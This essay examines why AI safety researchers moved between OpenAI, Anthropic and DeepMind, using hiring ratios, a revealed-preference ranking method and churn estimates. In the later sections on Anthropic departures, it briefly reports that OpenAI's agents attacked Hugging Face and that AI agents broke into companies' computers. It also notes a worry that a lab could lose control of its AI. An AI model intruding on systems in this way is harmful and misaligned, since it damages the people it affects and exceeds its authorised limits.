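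| Hiring at the two companies | Expected moves to Anthropic for each move back | Factor left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Both hire the same number of people | 3 | 2.7 |
| Anthropic hires twice as many people as OpenAI | 6 | 1.3 |
| Each hires in proportion to its size | 1 | 8 |
| Anthropic hires 35% more than OpenAI relative to its size | 1.35 | 5.9 |

The third row assumes that OpenAI is three times as large and has three times as many jobs to fill. These two effects cancel out, so there is no reason to expect more people to move one way than the other. The last row uses the hiring rates worked out from Zeki's figures (159 ÷ 118 ≈ 1.35) and is probably the most realistic of the four, though Zeki's figures mostly describe a later period than SignalFire's.

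Adjusting for how much each lab hires can also remove some of the preference one is trying to measure. Anthropic hires quickly partly because people want to work there, and SignalFire estimates that candidates accept 95% of its job offers. A company with the same number of vacancies would hire fewer people if more of them turned it down. So the factor left to explain may be somewhat larger than the table suggests. Counter-offers also hide some of the attraction, because people who accept them and stay do not appear in the flows. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million, and extra equity of $20 million or more, to people who were thinking of joining Sutskever's company.

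Engineers therefore probably did prefer Anthropic to OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, but by how much is very uncertain.

### Why a ranking of employers cannot separate pull from push

Economists have a more general way to infer preferences from job moves. Isaac Sorkin (2018), in *Ranking Firms Using Revealed Preference*, ranked American employers using government records of people moving directly from one to another. In his method, an employer scores highly if it attracts many people from other high-scoring employers and loses few. Each score depends on the others, so he solved for all of them together:

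score of a company = (its hires from other companies, each weighted by the score of the company they left) ÷ (the number of its own people who left for other companies)

If OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies, eight moves from OpenAI to Anthropic and one back would give Anthropic a score eight times OpenAI's. Sorkin then adjusted the scores for how large the employers were and how intensively they recruited, as the table above does for two companies. He found that people systematically move to some employers that pay less, which suggests they value other things about the job.

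The method shows which employer people prefer, but not why. Suppose an engineer rates OpenAI six out of ten as a place to work and Anthropic seven. She is unlikely to move for one point. If Anthropic improves to nine, or OpenAI falls to four, the gap becomes three points and she leaves. Her move looks the same in the records whether Anthropic attracted her or OpenAI drove her away.

Comparing staff flows with a third lab can help show whether Anthropic had become more attractive or OpenAI had become worse. In the first case, Anthropic should have drawn more people from every lab. In the second, people should have left OpenAI for many places, while the flow between Anthropic and the third lab stayed the same.

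### What DeepMind adds

SignalFire's ratio for DeepMind was almost eleven to one in Anthropic's favor, higher than OpenAI's. DeepMind had no part in the firing of Altman, the missing computing power or the exit agreements, so if OpenAI's faults explained the move to Anthropic, DeepMind's engineers should have been much less eager to go there. DeepMind's larger size accounts for part of its ratio. The most natural explanation for the rest is that Anthropic attracted engineers from both companies.

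DeepMind's ratio is more impressive given its employment contracts. Nolan reported in 2025 that DeepMind was enforcing non-compete clauses of six to twelve months on some researchers while continuing to pay their salaries. OpenAI could not enforce such clauses in California. DeepMind's clauses would have delayed moves to Anthropic and perhaps discouraged some. They may also have raised DeepMind's retention rate, if people serving out a non-compete still listed it as their employer.

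DeepMind, however, had a problem similar to OpenAI's. Its staff complained that Google had turned a research lab into a product team. A former engineer told Nolan in 2026 that people who joined before 2023 expected a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". DeepMind had also made it harder to publish research, with a six-month embargo on some papers. Brundage had similarly found OpenAI's publication rules too restrictive. Commercial pressure could therefore have pushed people from both labs to Anthropic.

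Comparing where DeepMind's leavers went avoids some of this difficulty, because they all left the same employer. Zeki found that 25% of those who left in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind's faults may explain why they left, but not why almost twice as many chose Anthropic as OpenAI. Anthropic may have been more attractive or had more suitable vacancies, and OpenAI's reputation may have put some people off. Still, one in seven chose OpenAI, so researchers were not generally avoiding it.

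Job applicants had a similar preference. Gergely reports that in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI together accounted for 51% of coaching requests at interviewing.io, a service that prepares engineers for job interviews. OpenAI's share was 16%, which leaves 35% for Anthropic. Most of these customers had presumably never worked at OpenAI, so bad experiences there cannot explain their choice. But they were software engineers applying in 2026, when Anthropic was about to go public, so their interest is weak evidence of what an alignment researcher wanted in 2024.

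### Whether the safety departures were ordinary churn

Moves between AI labs are common enough that a few safety researchers joining Anthropic need no special explanation. Axios describes the leading labs as a closely connected system of companies that hire from the same small pool of researchers, invest in one another and buy one another's services. Within a day of each other in June 2026, Google lost Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI.

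OpenAI's overall retention also looks normal for a large technology company, though poor compared with Anthropic's and DeepMind's. OpenAI kept 67% of its staff for two years, a slightly higher share than Meta.

The safety staff left much faster than OpenAI's staff overall. Kokotajlo estimated that about 14 of the 30 people working on AGI safety had left by August 2024, most of them that year. Across OpenAI, 67% of staff remain after two years, so if people leave at a steady rate, about 12% leave in any eight months. At that rate, the safety group would have lost about four people in eight months and about ten in two years.

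| Group of 30 people | Expected or estimated exits |
|---|---|
| Eight months at Anthropic's ordinary rate | 2 |
| Eight months at OpenAI's ordinary rate | 4 |
| Two years at OpenAI's ordinary rate | 10 |
| AGI safety staff, by Kokotajlo's estimate | 14 |

Ordinary churn can account for perhaps four of the 14 exits, so something particular to the safety teams must explain most of the others. It could have been the end of the Superalignment team, Leike's recruiting or both, and the rate of leaving doesn't show which. Kokotajlo's numbers are rough, and SignalFire's rate covers people in their first two years, who may leave more or less readily than longer-serving staff, but small errors could not account for a difference this large.

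DeepMind's eleven-to-one ratio matters less here. Anthropic's general appeal to engineers explains a steady flow towards it, but not why OpenAI's safety staff left so much faster than its other staff. For that, Anthropic would have had to appeal much more strongly to safety staff than to the others. It may well have done, but as with Leike, its reputation alone doesn't explain why they left in 2024 and not earlier.

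### Safety staff who moved to OpenAI

In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, where he had worked on AI safety, as its head of preparedness. It had advertised the stressful, well-paid job two months earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reports that Altman called him "by far the best candidate" and planned to work with him on changes across the company. Scandinaro wrote that AI could bring great benefits but also "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm", and that there was a lot to do and not much time.

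His move suggests that some serious safety researchers are still willing to work at OpenAI. He knew Anthropic from working there, and he left it for the company its founders had quit. He may have thought OpenAI's approach to safety was better than its reputation, or believed Altman's promise of changes.

But Scandinaro may have accepted because he thought OpenAI was worse prepared. A safety researcher can have more effect at a careless lab than at a careful one, especially if he runs the relevant team. Sorkin's method would record his move as a preference for OpenAI, but he may have preferred the job while thinking less of the company. Seniority could also explain the move, since OpenAI was offering him one of its top safety posts.

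Among the named safety staff, six people moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and one, Scandinaro, moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. This six-to-one ratio is close to SignalFire's eight to one, but that may be a coincidence, because one more move to OpenAI would reduce the ratio to three to one. Press coverage may also have missed junior researchers who made the same move to OpenAI.

Five of the six went to Anthropic after leaving OpenAI in 2024. In 2026 Vallone joined Anthropic, while OpenAI hired Scandinaro, as well as Weng from Thinking Machines. If safety researchers in general had found OpenAI intolerable, it should have struggled to hire two senior ones within six months. Either conditions there had improved since 2024 or researchers differed in how much they minded them. However, it is still unknown where several people who left OpenAI in 2026 will go, so the flow in its favour may not last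 once they take new jobs.

### Researchers who left Anthropic

Anthropic also loses people who worry about safety. Joe Benton left its safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, which evaluates AI models. He argued in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. "This is not about one particular company," he wrote. Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, but he attributed that partly to luck. He wanted outsiders to be able to see how quickly the labs' systems were improving, because otherwise a company could lose control of its AI without the public knowing.

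Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic less than two weeks later. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and was not on the safety staff. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though not fake. He said he was leaving the industry.

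Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested. It would have vested in about November, the month the company listed. Like Kokotajlo, he gave up money to leave, which makes his explanation more credible. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he could compare them directly. His earlier move from OpenAI would count in Anthropic's favour in a table of staff flows, but by the time he resigned he no longer thought either lab was acceptable.

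Benton and Coxon made much the same complaint as Adler and Robinson did after leaving OpenAI. If researchers at Anthropic resign over the race between labs, some of OpenAI's safety staff would probably have done so too, however well OpenAI had treated them. An explanation that depends entirely on Altman's honesty or on missing computing power is therefore too strong. So is one that depends entirely on recruitment, since neither Benton nor Coxon left for another lab.

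Their exits do much less to explain the 2024 departures from OpenAI. Both men left after a summer in which AI agents had broken into real companies' computers, when the dangers they described were easier to believe. They were also two people from a company of about 5,300, while OpenAI had lost nearly half of a group of 30. No loss on that scale has come to light at Anthropic, although it faced the same race. The race also doesn't fully explain why OpenAI broke its promise to give Leike's team computing power.
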